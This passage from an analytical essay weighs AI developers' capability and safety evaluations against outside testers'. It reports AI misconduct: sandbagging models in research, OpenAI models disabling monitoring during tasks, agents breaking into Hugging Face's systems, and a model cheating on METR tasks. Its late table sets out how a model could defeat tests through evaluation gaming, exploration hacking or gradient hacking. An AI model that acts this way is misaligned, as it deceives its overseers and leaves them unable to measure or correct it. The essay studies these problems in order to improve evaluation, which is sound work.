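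The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the known ceiling, however many answers they included. This may give some outsiders an advantage. Specialist biologists with permission to fine-tune a model could perhaps write better examples of laboratory planning than the developer's staff.

The researchers also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. A tester who can recognise a good answer but can't write one could use this method. It often worked, but the locked model had to get some answers right to begin with. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

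This 2024 study wasn't a fair test of prompting, because the researchers hadn't specifically tried to make the locks resist it. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting more directly in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used password-locked models and a tougher version whose internal activity, as well as its output, changed when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting could recover the hidden ability in both versions. On programming tasks, prompting failed with the tougher version, and only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse succeeded.

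In December 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published a harder test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours on methods that involved no training, mostly prompting, and classified only one of the five models correctly. Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, improved less when prompted than some of the honest models did.

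The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from each test brought out Cedar's full ability. The team still missed the other underperforming model, Oak, because it held back only on a hacking test that required tool use, and nobody had found time to set up training for that kind of task. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

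Training the models not to refuse did nothing to recover their abilities, unlike in *The Elicitation Game*. An outsider who receives a helpful-only model therefore can't assume tests will reveal everything it can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that training aimed only at open refusals could leave a model that answers every question but still performs below its ability.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model part of what the developer is trying to measure, so a high score afterwards may overstate what the model could already do. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from the password, so the training apparently did more than remove the lock. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. In noughts and crosses, most of the models became almost unbeatable after seeing a single game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat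 the winning moves.

Researchers are still looking for methods that don't require training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that changes a model's internal components. It finds the right components by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Prefilling alone recovers only part of the hidden ability. Testers with only black-box access couldn't use the full method because they can't change a model's internal components.

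All these experiments used artificial locks, which may be easier to undo than whatever would lead a real model to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues built both of their underperforming models from the same base model. The experiments show that prompting can miss a large hidden ability, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

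When fine-tuning worked, it often took very little data. An outsider with fine-tuning access and a few good examples would therefore gain much of the developer's advantage. Scale matters more for long reinforcement learning runs, such as the worst-case training OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

### What the developer's staff know

A developer can search the training data for test questions that the model has already seen, which can lead to a lower but more accurate score. An outsider usually has to look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Outsiders can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private, as OpenAI recommends.

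Experience with a model mostly saves testers from trying things that don't suit it. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a simple harness that takes an action, checks the result and repeats, while GPT-5 did better with one that generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing. Taylor and colleagues found that different honest models responded to different prompts, so their experience with one model misled them about the next. Nobody appears to have measured how much developers gain from this familiarity alone.

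Developers can share some of what they know with outside testers. OpenAI gives them guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, and since GPT-5 it has shown METR and Apollo Research the models' reasoning traces in some evaluations. But testers don't always learn what developers know. OpenAI writes that ARC-AGI-3 wasn't the first public test where it had traced surprisingly low scores to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

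Some outsiders have experience that a developer lacks. METR has run the same tasks on models from many companies, so it may recognise a problem that is new to any one company's staff.

### Academic tests of older models

The outsiders with the least access often publish results about models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic work on AI capabilities, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models, almost all of them published between January 2022 and April 2026. It rates the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The median paper used a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the models tested and the best available has been growing by about four points a year.

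The figure of 10.45 is less certain because most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests, and the auditors had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a rating, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers who gave dates may have been more careful than the rest, but this figure doesn't depend on estimated dates.

The gap also measures only the choice of model, not losses from weak elicitation, which are harder to assess because papers report so little about their methods. Only 21.2% of the full articles on models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. The audit uses a simple example to show how small losses could compound: if nine separate choices each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and the losses were independent, only 39% would remain. In reality the choices interact, so the example is not an estimate of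 the actual loss.

About half the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, even though the researchers tested particular models. A reader who sees that "AI" failed at a medical task may be reading about a cheap model with no tools and its reasoning switched off. The auditors did not repeat the tests with better models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change. Their results are a good reason to distrust an academic claim that current models lack an ability, but they don't show that developers' tests are better than those of specialist organisations such as METR, which often test the newest models and sometimes get access before release.

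### Do developers use their advantage?

The main objection to relying on developers' greater ability to draw out a model's capabilities is that they often don't use it. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a 2025 essay by a former OpenAI employee, makes this complaint and argues that companies should train special versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and its public reports didn't make clear that it had followed through.

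A reader who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability tests replied that his team had expected task-specific fine-tuning to become standard. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad that it still wasn't. According to another comment in the same discussion, companies sometimes have specialised versions of their models for internal use and don't seem to test those either.

Even when a developer fine-tunes a model, it may not do so well enough to bring out the model's full abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. Weak examples had failed to recover the full ability in their own experiments, so they thought less could be concluded from Anthropic's tests.

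Developers' written commitments go further than the practice the essay criticised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to fine-tune models on the ability being tested, optimise prompts and connect the most helpful tools. The company also promises to match the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this point and wanted more detail, including how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

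The advice on strong elicitation in OpenAI's 2026 playbook covers the harness, tools and budget but doesn't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote the playbook for outside testers, many of whom can't fine-tune its models, so the omission is weak evidence of what its own staff do. Frameworks and playbooks also can't establish whether task-specific fine-tuning had become normal by 2026, because that depends on what each company did for each model. A system card can support the claim that it had only if the card states whether the company trained the model on the dangerous task or just removed its refusals, whose examples it used, and whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

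Developers have a reasonable defence in some cases, since a specially trained version may overstate what attackers who can't train the model themselves could do. The defence is weaker if someone could steal the weights. It fails if the model already has the ability and the developer's prompts missed it, because a customer might later find a prompt that works.

When comparing two reports, a developer's advantage matters only if the developer used it. A company that could have fine-tuned its model but only ran a standard set of prompts has no better claim to have found the model's limits than an outsider who ran the same prompts.

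## How interests shape developers' and outsiders' reports

A developer's skill helps readers only if the company uses it and reports what it finds, and both depend partly on what the company stands to gain. Outside testers also have something to gain or lose. Readers comparing their reports therefore need to consider the *incentive gap*, the difference between the developer's interest in a particular result and the outside tester's.

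### How a true report can mislead

A company's interests can make its report on a model misleading even when every statement in it is true. Testing involves many judgment calls, and a team can make each one in good faith but still settle most of the doubtful ones in the company's favour.

The developer chooses the tests. To find out whether a model could help someone culture a virus, a team might give the model multiple-choice questions or ask biologists to grade its plan for an experiment. A model can look harmless if the test is too hard for any current model or too unlike laboratory work to reveal much.

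The developer also decides when to stop elicitation. Scores normally rise with effort, so this gives the company some control over the result. People tend to keep working when a result looks wrong, as OpenAI's staff did when GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. A surprisingly low score on a bioweapons test would be good news for the company, so a team with a launch date might not look for a fault. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's team has done it.

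Results also depend on which version of a model the developer tests. It might test an early checkpoint that is less capable than the final model, or a version that refuses dangerous requests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a company that reports only results with safeguards on can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

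A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. If experts average 40% on a test and a model gets 45%, the model crosses a threshold set at the experts' average but not one set at 60%. A company that picks its threshold after seeing the score can usually find a reasonable argument for the one that suits it. Scoring rules can matter as much. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR published both figures, but a less careful tester could have published only one.

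Finally, the company decides what to publish. If it never discloses a test, readers can't question that test the way they could question a threshold or checkpoint specified in the report.

### When a high score helps the company

Developers want high scores on tests that help sell their models, such as programming and mathematics. They generally want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can delay a launch or oblige the company to add expensive safeguards. The same company might therefore try too hard on a coding test and not hard enough on a virology test, so readers can't correct for its interests by adjusting all its scores downward.

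Some of a developer's statements therefore deserve more trust than a neutral tester's. Lawyers give extra weight to an *admission against interest*, a statement that harms the person who makes it, because people rarely make such statements unless they are true. In the table's invented figures, the developer misses or explains away more dangerous models than the neutral tester does, but it hardly ever raises a false alarm because it checks alarming results thoroughly.

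| | Developer | Neutral tester |
|---|---|---|
| Reports danger when the model is dangerous | 60% | 80% |
| Reports danger when the model is safe | 2% | 10% |
| Effect of a report of danger on the odds of danger | Multiplies them by 30 | Multiplies them by 8 |
| Effect of a report of no danger on the odds of danger | Divides them by about 2.5 | Divides them by 4.5 |

With these figures, the developer's admission is much stronger evidence than the neutral tester's warning, but its reassurance is weaker evidence than the tester's.

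Developers do sometimes disclose their own models' misconduct. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI also told METR about misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. METR took this as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to detect serious problems, since the company had found the incidents and shared them. But METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

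Reporting that a model is dangerous can also serve its developer's interests. A model that is good at finding security flaws is dangerous if criminals use it but useful to companies that want to fix their own software, so a high hacking score can help sell the model. A developer may also gain a reputation for candour by disclosing something that was about to come out anyway, and a developer that admits to one problem may still be hiding a worse one. Admissions deserve the most weight when they harm the developer, could have been withheld and do not help sell the model.

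### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence that AI developers report results selectively comes from their marketing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers like to cite the ranking when they launch a model.

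Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and then publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

Some of the benefit of doing this is luck. If a company enters N identical copies of a model, and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

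average best score ≈ true score + 1.5σ for N = 10, and true score + 2.0σ for N = 27

If the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high, even if every vote was genuine. The researchers tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model, and the two scores differed by 17 points.

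Meta's 27 versions weren't identical, and choosing the best of several different models is ordinary product development if the company then releases the one it chose. But the version of Llama 4 Maverick that came second on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

The large companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. The researchers more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test by training it on data from the site.

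The site's operators disputed the study, saying that any provider could submit models for testing and that a company that submits fewer isn't being treated unfairly. The researchers also had an interest, since several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The study is about companies seeking high scores, but a company could use the same method to understate a dangerous ability by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a warning that similar problems might arise in safety testing but don't claim that anyone has found them there.

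### What developers leave out of their safety reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three developers' safety reports against the STREAM standard. It covers the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests in the reports, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report, and all three authors settled disagreements together. They also sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams for comment.

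Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. But a single report usually met far fewer for any given test. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19, including criteria met only in part.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They lacked, among other things, example questions, a full account of how the company elicited the model's abilities, and a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Without the last two, readers can't tell whether the company stopped elicitation too early or moved its threshold.

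Two of the cases show how much an omission can matter. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The models had to pick a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling.

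OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this doesn't look like deliberate concealment. But it shows that a company can report an accurate score from a reasonable test and still give readers the wrong idea.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and perhaps matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

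The companies' interests may not explain the gaps. A developer may leave out a prompt because it would help an attacker or a competitor, or because nobody had time to write it up. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent party who can vouch for them publicly. The researchers didn't grade any reports by outside testers, so the study can't show that developers report their tests less fully than outsiders do. METR and SecureBio, which compete with developers for readers' trust, employ some of the people who wrote the standard.

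### Pollution audits and drug trials

Neither of these studies measures how much developers' interests distort their reports about danger. Researchers in other fields have come closer to measuring such effects.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited every year, and normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

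- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other people re-measure some of the readings.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. In the re-measurements, about 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants in that group then polluted less.

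The trial is strong evidence that outside testers are not always independent. These auditors came from separate firms and had the skill to take correct readings, but they failed to report most violations when the plants chose and paid them. AI developers also choose their testers and often pay them.

However, the effect probably wouldn't be the same size for AI. Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have invented their readings, which is much worse than stopping elicitation early. The four changes were also introduced together, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the fear of a second measurement. A second measurement would be harder to arrange for AI. Anyone with the right instrument can check a chimney, but checking a claim that a model lacks a capability takes a tester at least as skilled as the first. Random assignment would also be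 difficult because only a handful of organisations can do the work.

Drug trials are a closer match for the subtler kinds of bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

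Poor technique didn't explain the difference, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks and better on *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The remaining explanations include comparing against a weak rival treatment, giving the rival at the wrong dose, and leaving disappointing trials unpublished. An AI developer makes similar choices about which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, and which results to publish. If the usual checks can't detect the effect of sponsorship in medicine, a developer could probably meet every item in a reporting standard and still produce a slanted result.

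Manufacturers may sponsor trials of treatments that are more likely to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias. A drug company also usually wants its trial to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for danger wants to find nothing. Finding nothing is easier, because a half-hearted test is enough. The nearest medical equivalent to a dangerous capability is a side effect, and the review is inconclusive on side effects. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harm, but the estimate came from only four papers and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

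Both fields give reason to expect that interests will affect the results of AI evaluations too, even when the evaluators are competent. Neither study shows how much to adjust a developer's score.

### What outside testers stand to gain or lose

Outside testers' interests mostly come from their dealings with the developer, most obviously payment. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but a tester paid a flat fee may still hope for another contract.

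Even unpaid testers depend on developers for access. A non-profit that specialises in testing unreleased models can't do its work if developers stop inviting it, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as reported in Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Testers may therefore hesitate to criticise a developer harshly, even if nobody has threatened them. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a tester who softened a draft probably wouldn't say so.

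Other business with a developer can matter more to an evaluator than the fee for testing. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The two companies had already set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the models.

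If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, Accenture would be damaging a product it sells to its clients. Accenture has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025), so it has reasons to stay on good terms with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. It will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, so it could meet those conditions and still have a good deal to lose from an alarming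 report. There is no evidence that the partnership has influenced any of Faculty's findings.

Outside testers can have an interest in reporting alarming results, because such results attract attention and donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund groups that share their worry. Critics can also suspect a tester of favouring one company over its rivals. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

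### The right to approve publication

A developer that controls publication can affect an outside report even when the tester is independent. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, who must get written approval before publishing their research. The company says the review is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The excerpts give OpenAI more power than that description suggests. They treat as confidential any work a tester produces using a model that OpenAI hasn't released, including unreleased versions and snapshots of models. A tester who worked on an early checkpoint might therefore need permission to publish even after the finished model had gone on sale. The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so a tester can't freely tell readers what it has signed. (In one of the excerpts, most of the confidentiality ends after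 two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.)

METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that the review was for confidential material and wouldn't cover METR's conclusions about risk. It reports making no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public against relying on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

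That warning is itself an admission against interest, because it makes METR's own report sound less authoritative. Readers see only the reports that developers approved. Even if OpenAI has never blocked one, readers can't confirm that, and a tester who knows about the veto may write more cautiously from the start.

The terms of outside evaluations vary by developer and by evaluation. METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A newer agreement gives METR more independence. Channel NewsAsia reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what they cover. Both Anthropic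 and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers who work inside a company also depend on what its employees are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that July.

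OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the firings had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details.

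The researchers deny that they shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In posts in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

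Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI was trying to find out who had leaked information about the design of its Astra model to a news site. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had also helped METR analyse the Hugging Face logs. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but says this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt, who led the 2024 study of password-locked models and now works for METR, denies leaking anything to reporters.

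The public statements don't establish which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and it will share less with outsiders if it can't trust its staff to keep other things private. But the dismissals could make outside evidence worse under either account. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is really going on. If they are right, an outside tester could get every document it asked for and still not learn of a test the company never wrote up.

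OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations and that it remains committed to bringing evaluators inside. It has since described a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help whichever side is right, since employees would know what they could safely say and the company could more easily identify a real breach.

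### The Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The letter sets out what they would require of evaluators who work inside AI companies. They signed as individuals, but some run or work for testing organisations that would benefit if developers had to hire more evaluators on these terms.

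The five conditions would deal with different interests:

| Condition | Interest it would remove or reduce | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent of the developer, have full editorial control and disclose conflicts; they have no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on findings | Protecting a joint business, or earning a fee for a good result | Ordinary fees and the hope of more work |
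| Developers use several evaluators and let them publish disagreements | The developer's interest in finding one friendly tester | The developer may still choose all of them |
| Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms; the developer gets only a time-limited right to redact certain kinds of sensitive information | The developer's interest in suppressing an unwelcome conclusion | Disputes over what counts as sensitive |
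| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Fear of the cost of an unflattering report | No explicit guarantee of future access, and no protection for the developer's staff |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess risk, including private talks with staff | None directly, though the developer would find it harder to hide unfavourable tests | Evaluators may grow close to the people they work beside |

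Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its joint business with Anthropic, even though Anthropic doesn't own or govern it. METR's new agreement with Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because METR takes no payment, Anthropic can't veto publication, and METR can publicly object to redactions. METR's main remaining reason to please Anthropic is that it would like to be invited back.

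The condition on retaliation protects the evaluators, but an employee who speaks frankly to them could still lose their job. The dispute at OpenAI makes this gap more important. The signatories want evaluators to have candid conversations with staff, which will be difficult if the staff are unprotected.

### How large is the difference?

An outsider's independence is only valuable to the extent that its interests differ from the developer's. The simple model of the two scores can take this into account. Earlier, only the developer shaded its score, by *s* tasks. If the outsider also shades its score down, by *t* tasks, its figure is closer to the truth only when

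*s* − *t* > (*d* − *o*) × C

The left side is the effect of the incentive gap, and the right side is the developer's elicitation advantage. Suppose again that the developer's methods solve 70 tasks and the outsider's solve 65. If the developer hides six successes, it reports 64, and an outsider with no stake in the result is more accurate in reporting 65. But if the outsider leaves out just two successes to please the developer, it reports 63, and the developer's figure is more accurate.

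The gap can therefore be small even when the tester is a separate organisation. A consultancy that sells the developer's models, or a laboratory that needs written approval to publish, may want much the same result as the developer on a test for danger. Its report of "no danger found" then adds little unless it was also skilled at finding danger. The gap is wider for an unpaid tester who is free to publish. It may be smaller on questions where the developer has no strong preference, such as which of two harnesses suits a model better, and there the developer's greater knowledge matters more.

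## When each source tells the reader more

Readers need much less trust to accept that a model can do something than that it can't. If a tester shows that a model broke into a simulated company network, anyone with the same model and set-up can try the attack again, whether the tester works for the developer or a rival. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. That one success shows the model can complete the attack, even though it failed the other nine times.

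Someone still has to check that a success was real and that the model didn't, for example, find a solution file. Most readers can't check this, because they don't have the unreleased model or the tester has sensibly kept a jailbreak secret. The next best evidence is an admission that goes against the source's own interest. When the institute reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block them and described them in its own system card.

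A single run can't show that a model lacks an ability. The reader has to trust that the tester tried hard enough to find the ability and would have reported finding it. If a model succeeds one time in ten, for example, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would report that the model had failed. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers consider reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate, since a low rate is not very reassuring if attempts are cheap.

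### A worked example

A formula combines the tester's effort and candour. Let *p* be the reader's estimate, before any test, of the chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Let *s* be the chance that the test detects the capability if the model has it, and *h* the chance that the tester reports a detection without understating it. Assume that testers never raise false alarms.

If the model lacks the capability, the report is always reassuring. If the model has it, the tester finds and reports it with probability *sh*, so the report is reassuring with probability 1 − *sh*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the capability despite a reassuring report is

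*p*(1 − *sh*) / [*p*(1 − *sh*) + (1 − *p*)]

The figures in this table are invented, with *p* set at 0.30.

| Tester | *s* | *h* | Chance of the capability after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, fully candid | 0.5 | 1 | 17.6% |
| Developer, fully candid | 0.9 | 1 | 4.1% |
| Developer, candid half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 19.1% |

The two testers' reports are worth the same when 0.9 × *h* = 0.5, which makes the developer's *h* about 0.56. If the developer is more candid than that, its reassurance is worth more than the outsider's, despite its interest in the result. This ranking is the same whether the reader's starting estimate is 10% or 60%, although the final figures differ.

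The break-even point depends on the other assumptions. If stopping elicitation early lowers the developer's *s* to 0.6, the developer has to be candid at least 83% of the time to match the outsider. An outsider who needs the developer's permission to publish may not be fully candid either. If the outsider's *h* is 0.8 and the developer's *s* is still 0.9, the developer has to be candid only 44% of the time.

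Readers can't look up *s* or *h*, but they can look for evidence about both. A tester's access, time and budget are evidence about *s*, as is whether scores were still rising when the tester stopped. The contract's terms on publication and the tester's record of publishing unwelcome results are evidence about *h*. Honesty doesn't make up for a weak test, though. If an honest outsider with only a one in five chance of detecting the capability finds nothing, the reader's estimate falls only from 30% to 25.5%.

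### Two reports with the same blind spot

If the outsider and the half-candid developer miss or withhold dangers independently of each other, the chance that both would report no danger when the model is dangerous is 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5%. Two such reports would then lower the estimated chance of danger from 30% to 10.5%.

But both tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose that 40% of dangerous models are dangerous in a way that neither test can detect, perhaps because both testers use a harness that discards the model's reasoning. If each tester's overall record stays the same, the chance that both reassure us about a dangerous model rises to 42.5%. After two reassuring reports, the chance that the model is dangerous is then 15.4%, only slightly lower than the 17.6% after the outsider's report alone. Adding more testers with the same blind spot can't bring it below 14.6%.

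A developer that helps outside testers may improve their tests but also pass on its blind spots. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber protections, for example, it used malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied. For outside tests of the biological protections, OpenAI wrote some of the prompts and scoring rules. Experts wrote others and matched them to OpenAI's classification of biological risks. If that classification omits a route to a weapon, OpenAI and the outside testers will probably both miss it.

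OpenAI tries to avoid this problem in its own protections. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to handle dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that detect such requests, so that the two would be less likely to fail together. Readers can check whether two tests are separate in the same way. An outsider who writes new questions, builds a different harness and imagines a different attacker may add more than a better-equipped outsider who repeats the developer's test.

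### Sandbagging and what a low score can show

A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, can hide an ability from every tester, so that a skilled developer and a hurried outsider record the same low score. How far they can trust that score depends on their method and on what they assume about the model. Sandbagging doesn't undermine findings that a model has an ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

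In Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), each method depends on a different assumption:

| Method | What testers have to assume | How a model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without further training | No *evaluation gaming* | It recognises the test and gives whatever answer suits it |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | No *exploration hacking* | It never produces a success, so training has nothing to reward |
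| Fine-tuning on examples drawn from the same pool as the test questions | No *gradient hacking* | It reasons in a way that stops the training from changing its behaviour |

Hubinger expects prompting to become untrustworthy as models advance, because a model can recognise a test more easily than people can imitate real use. A cautious model could assume that everything is a test until it sees something no tester could produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Exploration hacking is easier to counter, because testers can first train the model on people's examples, even weak ones, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to reward. Gradient hacking would require a model to predict how training would alter its own thinking, which Hubinger considers so difficult that he would trust fine-tuning on good examples until models are well beyond human ability.

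Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from January 2025, is more worried about ordinary failures. It breaks the case for prompting a helpful-only model into three claims:

1. The testers have listed the ways in which the model might underperform. Apart from sandbagging, it might still be averse to harmful tasks, or it might imitate what a person would do when it could do better.
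2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these. That is plausible for a general aversion to harm, which would show up during the training and let the developer correct it.
3. Whatever remains is unlikely. The difficult case is a model that sandbags only on the few tasks that matter most, since helpful-only training may never touch them.

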